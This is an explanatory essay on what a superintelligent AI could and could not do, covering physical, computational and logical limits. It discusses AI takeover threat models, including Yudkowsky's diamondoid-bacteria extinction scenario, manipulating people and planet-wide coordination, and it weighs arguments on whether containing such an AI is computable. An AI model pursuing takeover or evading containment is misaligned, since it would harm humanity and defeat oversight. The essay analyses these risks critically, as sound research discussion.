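# What a superintelligent AI could and could not do, and the comparisons with weapons and gods

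## What superintelligence means, and the kinds of limit that could bind it

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical AI that would far exceed human ability on virtually all cognitive tasks. It differs from narrow systems such as chess engines, which already beat every human at one task. It also differs from human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that such a machine could design a better one, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Researchers still disagree about whether and when anyone will build a superintelligence. They disagree just as much about what it could do, and forecasts of its dangers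 and benefits depend on the answer.

People often describe superintelligent AI by comparing it with weapons or gods. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) presented the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as a warning of a danger greater than nuclear weapons, and writers who deny that an AI would be "omniscient" or "omnipotent" are borrowing theologians' words for God. Each comparison implies something about what a superintelligence could do, since a bomb does one thing when someone sets it off and an almighty God can do anything. Judging the comparisons therefore requires knowing which limits would bind a superintelligence.

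### The definitions in use

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in nearly every field, including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. He left open whether it runs on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not single intellects, and they do worse than one brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book defines superintelligence similarly, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

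*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a much higher bar. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly an entire research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. It should also finish sooner, by a factor of perhaps ten or more. The experts get only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited tools they could first build a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem. A formal scale, the Legg-Hutter score, underlies this informal bar. It averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. AIXI, a theoretical best learner that no computer can run, is at the top of the scale. The report places ASI somewhere between an ordinary person and AIXI.

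*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, goes further still. It defines a superintelligence as having arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or as much computing power, memory and bandwidth as one likes, constrained only by the laws of physics. This definition is more a tool for proving limits than a forecast, because if such a mind cannot do something, no weaker mind can either. But a feat that is possible for a mind of unlimited ability may be far beyond any machine that people actually build.

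What a superintelligence could do can therefore depend on the definition. One example is whether it could outdo the world's cancer researchers over a decade. Bostrom's 1998 definition doesn't settle this, because it compares the machine with the best individual brains. Under the DeepMind definition, the answer is close to yes by stipulation. Under Heninger and Johnson's, the answer is yes where thinking limits the research and unknown where data does. Other answers are the same under every definition. None of these machines could predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon three months from now. People can easily begin an argument with the modest definition, which sounds achievable, and end it with the powers of the unlimited one. The expert-group standard is the most useful for questions about power, because the people who would have to control or resist a superintelligence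 would be working in organised groups.

### What digital hardware would add

Genewein and colleagues trace the advantages of a digital mind to its developers having the complete program. Anyone who has the program can run it on another machine, speed it up, pause it or copy it. They list six advantages, all of which grow as computers improve.

Several of AI's advantages over humans concern speed and capacity. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, already have fast input and output, and can take in several books in seconds. More computing power also speeds up their thinking, by running each step faster or more steps in parallel. An AI's memory can grow far beyond a human's, both for facts and for what it can hold in mind at once. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes figures from Bostrom's 2014 book. Neurons fire at most about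 200 times a second, whereas a microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, whereas optical signals can travel at the speed of light, 300 million metres a second. For any two parts of a brain to exchange signals within a hundredth of a second, the brain can fill only about a tenth of a cubic metre, but an optically connected computer could be the size of a dwarf planet and meet the same limit. The excerpt also puts human working memory at four or five items.

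These ratios compare components, and a machine whose parts switch ten million times faster does not think ten million times better. The brain makes up for slow parts by using close to 100 billion of them in parallel. Faster thinking is also not necessarily better thinking. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) used the writer Vernor Vinge's example of a dog, which would still be unlikely to play chess if it thought faster. Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game, and that nobody will know until someone tests this on an accurately simulated dog.

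The remaining advantages have less to do with speed. A program can move from one computer to another, perhaps while it is running. Its owner can copy it exactly, so a new copy starts with everything the old one has learned, whereas a human child starts from nothing. Copies can also share experience. Developers can record what one copy did and use the record to train the rest, or pool the raw learning signal when the copies are alike. These advantages matter a great deal for the expert-group standard. Genewein and colleagues consider a case in which no single AI ever rises much above human level but computing power keeps growing, so that someone can run millions of copies. Such a collective might outperform any human organisation. Which kinds of problem this would work for is an open question, as they acknowledge.

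A machine's ability to take in and give out more information than people can may also have a drawback. Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can exchange so little information, and that a machine without this limit may never learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to pass on some of those models, but it is unclear whether it passes on enough.

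### Six kinds of limit

Genewein and colleagues contrast these advantages with six kinds of limit. Most kinds include hard limits, which no amount of intelligence can remove because they follow from physics, logic or missing information.

| Kind of limit | A plain example |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal outruns light, so a machine on Earth waits about six minutes for a reply from Mars even when the planets are closest. |
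| Real time | To learn whether a drug lengthens life, someone has to wait while the patients live, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace the trial. |
| Manipulation of matter | A perfect design for a chip factory still leaves the factory to build, which takes time, energy and materials. |
| Ignorance | No instrument measures the atmosphere with complete precision, and the small errors eventually ruin a weather forecast. |
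| Computational complexity | Provably perfect chess requires a search through more lines of play than even a very advanced computer could examine. |
| Logic | No program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. |

Genewein and colleagues warn against using their version of the table as a checklist for particular feats, such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. The same warning applies to the table here. No known law of physics or logic forbids a human body that stays healthy for much longer than bodies do now. But work on curing ageing would meet at least two of the six limits, because clinical trials run in real time and much of the relevant biology is unknown. We cannot tell from the limits how many years the trials would take, or how many of them better theories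 could make unnecessary. The limits therefore don't justify either promising that superintelligence will cure ageing or ruling it out.

Chess shows why this list of limits, though solid, predicts little. Complexity theory mostly concerns the hardest instances of a type of problem, and usually exact solutions. A superintelligence will never play provably perfect chess, but existing engines do not either, and they still beat every human because good rules of thumb capture most of the value of perfect play with a tiny fraction of the computation. For a negative result to matter in practice, it would have to show both that a problem is hard and that it has no good approximate solution. According to Genewein and colleagues, theorists know much less about approximations than about exact solutions. For many problems, the only way to learn how good a shortcut is, and how much computation it needs,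 may be to find it and run it. The researchers therefore recommend measuring what AI systems do and extrapolating from there, with theory as a supplement, though they acknowledge that such extrapolations have sometimes failed.

### Whether limits exist, how far off they are, and whether they matter

People arguing about the limits of superintelligence often treat three questions as one: whether hard limits exist, how far above human ability they lie, and whether they would affect the outcome of a contest between the machine and people. Knowing that hard limits exist does not answer the other two questions.

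A task's headroom is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Chess evidently had a lot of headroom. Heninger and Johnson point out that headroom can be small either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nobody could ever do it well, like forecasting the weather beyond about ten days. Yampolskiy adds checkers, for which researchers have computed an optimal solution that no further intelligence can improve on.

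Tic-tac-toe also shows how a limit can lie exactly at human level and still fail to protect anyone. In *Superintelligent*, a 2016 reference entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that a superintelligence cannot beat a competent human at the abstract game. In a real game, a superintelligence with a strong goal of winning might sabotage its opponent. The rules limit only what happens on the board, so they don't protect the human from anything the AI does outside the game.

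In a discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter criticized Heninger and Johnson for merging the claim that "superintelligence is not omniscient" with the claim that "there is not much headroom above humans." He accepted the first but rejected the second. He argued that an AI imitating ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at a hundred times human speed, would be far more capable than humanity without knowing everything.

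In his exchange with Yampolskiy, Walsh argued against a technological singularity, the idea that a machine able to redesign itself would become exponentially more intelligent. In 2016 he nevertheless expected AI to become superhuman within 30 or 40 years. His "limits of intelligence" argument starts from physics, where nothing can accelerate past the speed of light and nobody can predict when a given radioactive atom will decay. Other limits emerge from complexity. He cited Dunbar's number, which uses a correlation between brain size and group size in primates to estimate that human social groups are limited to 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh suggested that intelligence may have a similar limit, and saw no reason to suppose that it is either close to the human level or far above it. In a companion argument he added that faster machines do not make undecidable problems decidable, and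 that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem, even approximately.

Yampolskiy had published similar arguments in 2015, and he agreed that the limits are real. His reply was that they may lie so far away that no machine reaches them in practice, in which case they would not visibly slow anything down. As for undecidable problems, a machine does not have to solve them to count as superintelligent, and there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. (He also suggested that the constants of physics might change over time. This does little for his case, since physicists have no accepted evidence of it.)

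Walsh and Yampolskiy both think that hard limits exist, but each says only how far away they "may" be, and neither measures the distance. Yampolskiy has the stronger argument on hardware. Walsh grants that the physical limits on an electronic machine are likely to be much higher than those on a brain, and Dunbar's number is an awkward example for him because it rises with brain size. Walsh's argument is stronger for problems that have no good approximate solution, but as Genewein and colleagues make clear, theorists cannot yet say which of the problems people care about are of this kind. The two men say almost nothing about a contest with humans, because they were debating runaway growth. A machine could stop growing well short of every limit Walsh names and still outperform tens of thousands of experts. His paper gives no grounds for thinking that people would be safe from such a machine,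 and he does not present it as reassurance.

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos, the growth of tiny disturbances into large ones, could limit a superintelligence in a contest with humans. If chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, a superintelligence should find it harder to manipulate people and to control them precisely for long. One LessWrong commenter replied that people of ordinary intelligence manipulate each other all the time. Another pointed to pinball, where experts cope with chaos by keeping the ball out of the regions where its path becomes unpredictable. A more sympathetic reader found the limit mildly reassuring, because if the machine's influence fades unless it is renewed, a person could escape it by spending time in the countryside. How much the limit matters depends on what the machine would need to do to win. Steering one person exactly,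 for years, with no further contact, may well be impossible. Getting enough people to cooperate for a few weeks takes far less foresight, and human politicians and fraudsters already manage it.

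## Physical limits on computing, signalling and building

A superintelligence would have to run on a machine, and every machine uses energy, takes up space and gives off heat. Genewein and colleagues name four bounds from fundamental physics: the speed of light, Landauer's principle, Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound. The last three apply specifically to computing or storing information. Physicists can quantify each bound, so we can ask how far it lies above the human brain.

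### Energy, speed and memory

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy a computer must use to erase information. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 without checking which. Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that the basic laws of motion never destroy information, so the record of the old value must go into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2012 physicists in France and Germany measured the heat from erasing a single bit and found that it approached this value when they erased the bit slowly.

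The bound applies only to steps that lose information. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 loses none, because a second flip restores the original. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any computation entirely in reversible steps, and so in principle without giving off heat. But real machines make errors, and erasing each error gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at room temperature is enough power to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second (additions or multiplications of the kind that AI chips do) would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, also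 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it uses several hundred watts.

A single operation, such as a multiplication, can erase many bits. But at Landauer's limit, 20 watts is enough for seven million erasures per operation at Carlsmith's figure, and the H100's power is enough for roughly 200 million. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that an efficient chip has to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for a simple 4-bit operation. Even if every operation took 3,000 erasures, a machine running at Landauer's limit on the brain's power could do over two thousand times as many operations as Carlsmith's figure. The comparison is loose, because nobody knows how many bits a brain erases.

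Energy also limits computing speed. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any physical system to move from one distinguishable state to another, and more energy makes that time shorter. In the 1960s Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined a version of this idea with Einstein's E = mc² and calculated a maximum of 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of computer (c²/h, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant). Even at that speed, tasks that grow exponentially can become impractical. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, could try every 256-bit encryption key in about two minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take nearly 10⁷² years.

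Jacob Bekenstein's 1981 bound limits how much information a physical system can hold. The system's entropy, which measures this capacity, cannot exceed 2πkRE/ħc, where R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, E is the system's total energy, including the energy of its mass, and ħ is h divided by 2π. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Black holes reach the bound exactly. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein examined several supposed counterexamples, including systems at very low temperature, and found the mechanism that keeps each one within the bound.

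Lloyd calculated the limits that physics sets on a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop." Its energy E is mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and its maximum speed is 2E/πħ, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second (four times Bremermann's figure). It could store about 10³¹ bits, far fewer than Bekenstein's bound permits. To reach these limits, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. It would need to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations to avoid overheating. Even then, it would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

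Nobody will build this machine, and Lloyd doubts that anyone could. His more modest version is more informative. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and ordinary electromagnetic forces switched the bits, the computer could reach about 10⁴⁰ operations a second without exploding. Lloyd leaves open how anyone would control it or get data in and out.

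Physicists disagree about the exact limits on computing speed. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, constructed theoretical systems whose computing speed can grow without limit relative to their energy. He argues that energy alone therefore sets no maximum speed, and that proving there is one also requires limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals travel. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues for limits a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel computation and a billion times lower for serial computation. Even a limit a billion times lower than Lloyd's would allow more than 10⁴¹ operations a second, far more than the brain performs.

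### The nearer limits of engineering

Existing hardware falls so far short of the quantum bounds partly because it uses matter wastefully. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out that each logic gate in an ordinary chip moves millions of electrons. Biological information processing is also far slower than the bound allows, except in photosynthesis.

Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient ordinary silicon chips could become. They added up the energy used to switch transistors, the energy used to charge the wires between them, and the energy lost to current leaking through the transistors. Moving a single bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, four times as much as an entire 16-bit operation. Their central estimate for the best possible chip is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. They aimed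 for accuracy within a factor of ten. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, chips would reach this limit in about two decades. The estimate excludes reversible chips, which could be more efficient but would need a very different design.

| System | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain, 20 watts (Carlsmith's estimate of what would match it) | 10¹⁵ |
| Nvidia H100, several hundred watts | 10¹⁵ |
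| Ordinary silicon at its efficiency limit, 20 watts (Ho and colleagues) | 10¹⁷ |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus (Lloyd) | 10⁴⁰ |
| One kilogram turned entirely into energy (Lloyd) | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

The rows count different kinds of operation, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Still, a roughly hundredfold advantage over the brain at equal power seems achievable without new technology, and data centres can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts.

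A superintelligent AI would need hardware to run on, and its electricity use would grow quickly with scale. Dan Roberts, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that a million servers with eight H100 chips each would draw about as much power as New York City at its summer peak, not counting cooling. He also calculates that roughly 10³⁷ servers piled together would collapse into a black hole, but this limit has little practical importance because the whole mass of the Earth would make fewer than 10²³ servers. Electricity is a more serious constraint. It could delay a superintelligence or restrict how many copies run at once, and early on the machine would depend on whoever supplies its power. But this constraint does not keep the machine's abilities at a human level. Roberts similarly thinks physical limits matter if one imagines AI as an infinitely powerful god, but probably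 don't if one imagines it as a technology, even an extremely transformative one.

### The speed of light

The rule that no signal outruns light already affects chips. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100, so parts that have to exchange data every cycle must sit close together. Over longer distances the delays add up:

| Distance | Shortest possible wait for a reply |
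|---|---|
| To the far side of the Earth, along the surface | 0.13 seconds |
| To Mars at its farthest | About 44 minutes |
| To the nearest star beyond the Sun | About 8.5 years |

The limit applies to every kind of influence, including messages, weapons and gravity. An event's light cone is the region of space and time that a signal from the event can reach without travelling faster than light. When Mars is ten light-minutes away, nothing anyone on Earth does now can affect it for the next ten minutes. The past is also outside the cone. A superintelligence might reconstruct a burned manuscript from surviving copies and quotations, or destroy the evidence that the manuscript ever existed, but it could not prevent the fire. Quantum entanglement does not get around the limit. Measurements on two entangled particles can be more strongly correlated than classical physics allows, but experimenters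 cannot use them to send a message.

The faster a mind thinks, the more signal delays matter when its parts are far apart. For a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person, a reply from the far side of the Earth, which takes 0.13 seconds, arrives after about a day and a half of thinking time. A reply from Mars at its closest takes more than eleven years of thinking time, and one from the nearest star takes over eight million. Lloyd's ultimate laptop has the same problem within a single litre, since each of its bits could flip about ten billion times while a signal crosses it.

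A compact machine is better than a large one for tasks in which each step depends on the last, but a large machine suits tasks that split into independent pieces. A superintelligence spread across the solar system could slow down to keep its parts in step, or it could let each part think for itself. Independent parts would learn different things while they waited for messages. They could agree in advance on what to do in many situations, but they could not consult each other in time to deal with an emergency. They would be like the governors of an old empire, who had to act for months without instructions. Whether they stayed loyal to a common plan would depend on their goals rather than on physical limits.

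The speed-of-light limit gives people on Earth hardly any protection. Light could travel halfway around the planet in about 0.07 seconds, and a signal in optical fibre takes about 0.1 seconds. People typically need around 0.2 seconds to react to something they see. A machine with the right equipment everywhere could therefore coordinate actions across the whole planet before anyone noticed.

### Building things

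Computing and signalling change the world only if something then moves matter. Even a perfect design takes time, energy and materials to build. Genewein and colleagues add that some arrangements of matter are logically possible but cannot exist in a finite space with finite energy. A lasting block of the metal francium, for example, is impossible whatever the design, because half the atoms in even its most stable form decay in 22 minutes. How quickly a very fast mind could build things that can exist is a separate question, but energy, at least, is plentiful in principle, since the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries several thousand times the power that humanity uses.

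People disagree about whether molecular nanotechnology could exist. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out designs in *Nanosystems* (1992). He imagined tiny machines that hold reactive molecules in exact positions, so that the molecules bond where the designer wants. Many of his designs use "diamondoid" materials, in which carbon atoms form strong, stiff frameworks like those in diamond. Such machines might build almost anything, including copies of themselves, from cheap raw materials.

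Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought that this could not work. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he described two problems, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". He argued that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling every atom around it, and that a machine's fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too large to fit. The atoms would also stick to the fingers. Drexler replied in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003 that his machines would not need such fingers, since enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins in cells) assemble molecules without them. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and that living things cannot make steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water.

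I think Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since he proposed positioning whole molecules and Smalley had criticized a different machine. Smalley's question about chemistry was good, and calculations alone could not answer it. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the subject in *A Matter of Size*. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and called for experiments.

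The dispute matters here because nanotechnology is central to Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known description of how an AI could kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), the AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that turns them into proteins, and persuades somebody to mix them. The proteins form a simple factory, which builds better machinery, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and common elements in the air. These bacteria spread around the world, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same time. Yudkowsky offered this as a lower bound on what a powerful intelligence could do, and expected a real one to find something better.

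In 2023 a physicist writing as titotal examined the idea in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?* and found that the phrase came from Yudkowsky, with no research on diamondoid bacteria behind it. The nearest scientific work, on building diamond structures a few carbon atoms at a time, consisted mostly of simulations by a small group of researchers, and experimenters had not managed even the early steps. Slow progress by a few people is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, but the criticism does undercut the use of diamondoid bacteria as a lower bound. A lower bound should be something we have good reason to believe is possible, and nobody has shown that these machines would work, let alone that an AI could design them without a long series of experiments.

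Biology proves that self-replicating molecular machines are possible. Some bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes when food is plentiful, and algae grow from sunlight, air, water and a few minerals. Some natural replicators already kill people. But bacteria stop multiplying when they run out of food, and they have to cope with predators, waste and copying errors. Biology doesn't show whether tougher machines made of diamond could exist. As Roberts quotes him, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that an AI might "build artificial life forms or bootstrap straight to postbiological molecular manufacturing." Billions of years of life show that something like the first can work, while the second is still a conjecture. A dangerous AI that could do the first would not need the second, so people might not be much safer even if Smalley is right about assemblers.

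### Whether unknown physics could lift the limits

All these limits assume that physicists have the relevant laws right. The question-and-answer page *What could a superintelligent AI do, and what would be physically impossible* raises the objection that they may not. Many observations supported Newton's theory of gravity, but astronomers and physicists later found conditions in which it failed, and Einstein replaced it. A superintelligence that found a similar gap in current physics might be able to do things that now look impossible. For instance, if signals could travel faster than light, it could affect events outside its light cone.

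Nobody can rule this out, since physicists still have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. But much of the older physics remained useful after past revolutions. Engineers still use Newton's laws for bridges and most spaceflight, because Einstein's theory gives almost the same answers at ordinary speeds and in weak gravity. Any future theory will likewise have to agree with the experiments already done. New theories have also added limits. Newton's physics had no maximum speed, and relativity introduced one. Quantum mechanics limited how precisely anyone can know a particle's position and momentum together.

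Some claimed limits have turned out to be wrong. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could not have shone for more than tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of years, because no known source of energy could keep it going longer. He was wrong by a large factor because he did not know about nuclear fusion. In computing, Lloyd recounts that in the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must give off kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer later showed, without any new physics, that only operations that lose information must do so.

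Kelvin's limit rested on a list of known energy sources, which turned out to be incomplete. The conservation of energy, which he also used, survived. This suggests being more suspicious of a limit when it amounts to "we know of no way to do this" than when it follows from a principle that has held up across many kinds of experiment. The claim that no one could make diamondoid machines is of the first kind. The bans on faster-than-light signals and perpetual motion are much stronger. A superintelligence might still overturn one of them, but only if the law were false in a way that a machine could use. Finding out might also take experiments under conditions that no existing laboratory can create.

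## Limits from logic and from the difficulty of computation

Some of the firmest limits on a superintelligence come from logic, because experiments cannot overturn a mathematical proof as they might one day overturn a law of physics. The theorems behind these limits are narrower than people often assume. Other limits come from the amount of computation a problem needs. Most of these rest on conjectures, and AI systems appear to have refuted one of those conjectures in October 2026.

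### What Turing, Rice and Gödel proved

The halting problem is to work out, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

A modern version of the proof starts by assuming that a program H can always determine whether a given program will halt on a given input. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P would halt if given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D halts. When D is run on its own text, it therefore halts if H's output was that it would run forever, and runs forever if H's output was that it would halt. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

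The theorem rules out any single method that is right about every program, but it allows methods that are right about a particular program, or about most of the programs people write. In the 2000s, for example, Microsoft researchers built Terminator, a tool that could prove that many routines in Windows device drivers always finish.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result to almost anything a user might want to know about a program's output. No single method can decide, for every program, whether it adds numbers correctly. The same is true of any other property of the results a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Rice's theorem covers only the results. A checker can still easily count a program's instructions, or run it for a million steps to see whether it halts by then.

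Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to any set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, that a program can list, and that is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any such set, some true statement about whole numbers has no proof from those axioms. The halting problem, which no program can solve, helps explain why. If one set of axioms proved every truth about which programs halt, and nothing false, a program could solve the halting problem for any program P by searching through all possible proofs until it found a proof of either "P halts" or "P never halts".

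Gödel's theorem therefore rules out a single consistent system that proves every arithmetical truth. A statement that cannot be proved in one system may still be provable in another. Goodstein's theorem, which concerns sequences of whole numbers that grow enormously before they fall to zero, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic, but mathematicians have proved it using set theory.

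These theorems limit a superintelligence only if no physical device can compute more than an ordinary program can. Fox (2024) defends this assumption, known as the physical Church-Turing thesis, in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Quantum computers are consistent with it, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though it may need exponentially more time. No known physical process contradicts the thesis, though it is not a theorem. People have no known way around the theorems either, so they give us no advantage over a machine.

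### Whether containment is incomputable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used the halting problem to argue that nobody could reliably control a superintelligence. Their argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligence is a machine with a program R. The program takes the state of the world, D, as input, and the machine acts on the world according to the output.
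2. Containing the machine means stopping it whenever R would harm humans on input D, and letting it act otherwise. Whoever contains it must therefore be able to decide whether R will do harm.
3. No method can decide this for every program. Take any program T and write a new one that first runs T in isolation and then carries out a harmful action. The new program does harm if T halts and no harm if T runs forever, so a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem.
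4. A superintelligence can simulate any program whatever, its input can be anything that such a program could receive, and it has at least one harmful action available.
5. Checking it is therefore as hard as checking every program, and no program can contain it.

The link between harm and halting is sound. The usual objection is that a result about all programs implies little about one program that engineers have built to be checkable. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets a specification, works only for restricted kinds of program, and they argue that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. Their argument has some merit, because if a machine will run any program its input describes, no checker can predict its behaviour on every input, even though the machine's own program is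 fixed.

But engineers can prove that a program will never do certain things even when they can't predict what it will do. The operating-system kernel seL4, for example, has a computer-checked proof that it stops the programs running on it from changing memory they don't have permission to change. The proof holds for any program, even if nobody can determine whether that program will ever halt.

The argument also depends on a demanding definition of containment, under which the controller must allow every harmless action. A controller that blocks everything it cannot verify would fail this definition but would still contain the machine. It might require the machine to supply a proof that each plan meets a safety specification, since a simple program can check a proof that only a superintelligence could find. However, this controller would also block many harmless and useful plans. A time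 limit also helps, because whether a program does something within a fixed number of steps is always decidable in principle.

Fox objects to a related claim, that Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a machine is intelligent or harmful. He finds that the theorem does not in general apply to such traits. He adds that proofs may be possible for certain designs and certain requirements, such as people being able to switch the system off.

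These replies rebut the claim that mathematics rules out containment, but they do not show that anyone could achieve it. Nobody has written a formal definition of harming humans, and current AI systems consist of billions of learned numbers that nobody arranged for easy checking. The proofs about seL4 assume that the hardware works as specified, and even then an AI could persuade someone through a channel it has permission to use. The halting problem would also limit the AI, which could not have an infallible general test for whether a rival or a successor was safe.

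To show how hard checking can be, Alfonseca and colleagues describe "busy beavers", the simple machines that write the most symbols before they halt. When they wrote, about 40 machines with only five internal states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case. But whether one six-state machine halts depends on a number puzzle much like the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. People can solve particular cases without a general method, but they can still fail on very small programs.

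### Hard problems and the cases people meet

Even when a method exists, it may take too long. In the travelling-salesman problem, a salesman has to visit every city on a list once and return home by the shortest route. For n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible round trips, where (n − 1)! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n − 1. Twenty cities give about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips, which a computer could check in two years at a billion a second. Sixty cities give about 7 × 10⁷⁹, which would take the same computer 2 × 10⁶³ years. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter, at 10⁴⁰ operations a second, would need more than 10³² years.

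A better method helps far more than a faster machine. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that takes roughly n²2ⁿ steps, or 4 × 10²¹ for 60 cities. The work still grows exponentially, about doubling with each extra city. If a method took n³ steps, doubling the number of cities would multiply the work by only eight.

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient method can always answer. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. "Is there a round trip through all these cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone can add up the distances on a proposed route. It is also NP-complete, which means an efficient method for it would give an efficient method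 for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no such method exists, and so that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

These limits apply to methods that must work on every possible map, and real maps are often much easier. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within a hundredth of one per cent of the best, which would have been close enough for a delivery company. Proving that his route was the best took them until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer. In 2006 William Cook and colleagues solved an even larger case exactly, with 85,900 points from a chip-design problem.

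The gap between worst and usual cases is even more striking for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP), even in a simplified model with two kinds of amino acid on a grid. This worst-case result did not rule out accurate predictions for real proteins. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a typical error of about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom.

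AlphaFold did not refute the theorem, because natural proteins are not worst cases. Evolution has favoured chains that fold quickly and reliably, and a chain whose best fold was very hard to compute would also have trouble reaching it physically. AlphaFold could also learn from the many structures already measured and from related proteins in other species. It does less well on proteins with few known relatives, and some proteins have no fixed shape to predict. As Drexler argued in 1981, a designer has an easier task than a biologist, because the designer can choose chains whose folding is easy to predict. The hardness of protein folding is therefore not a good enough reason to doubt that a superintelligence could build dangerous molecular machines.

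### Complexity as a barrier to AI

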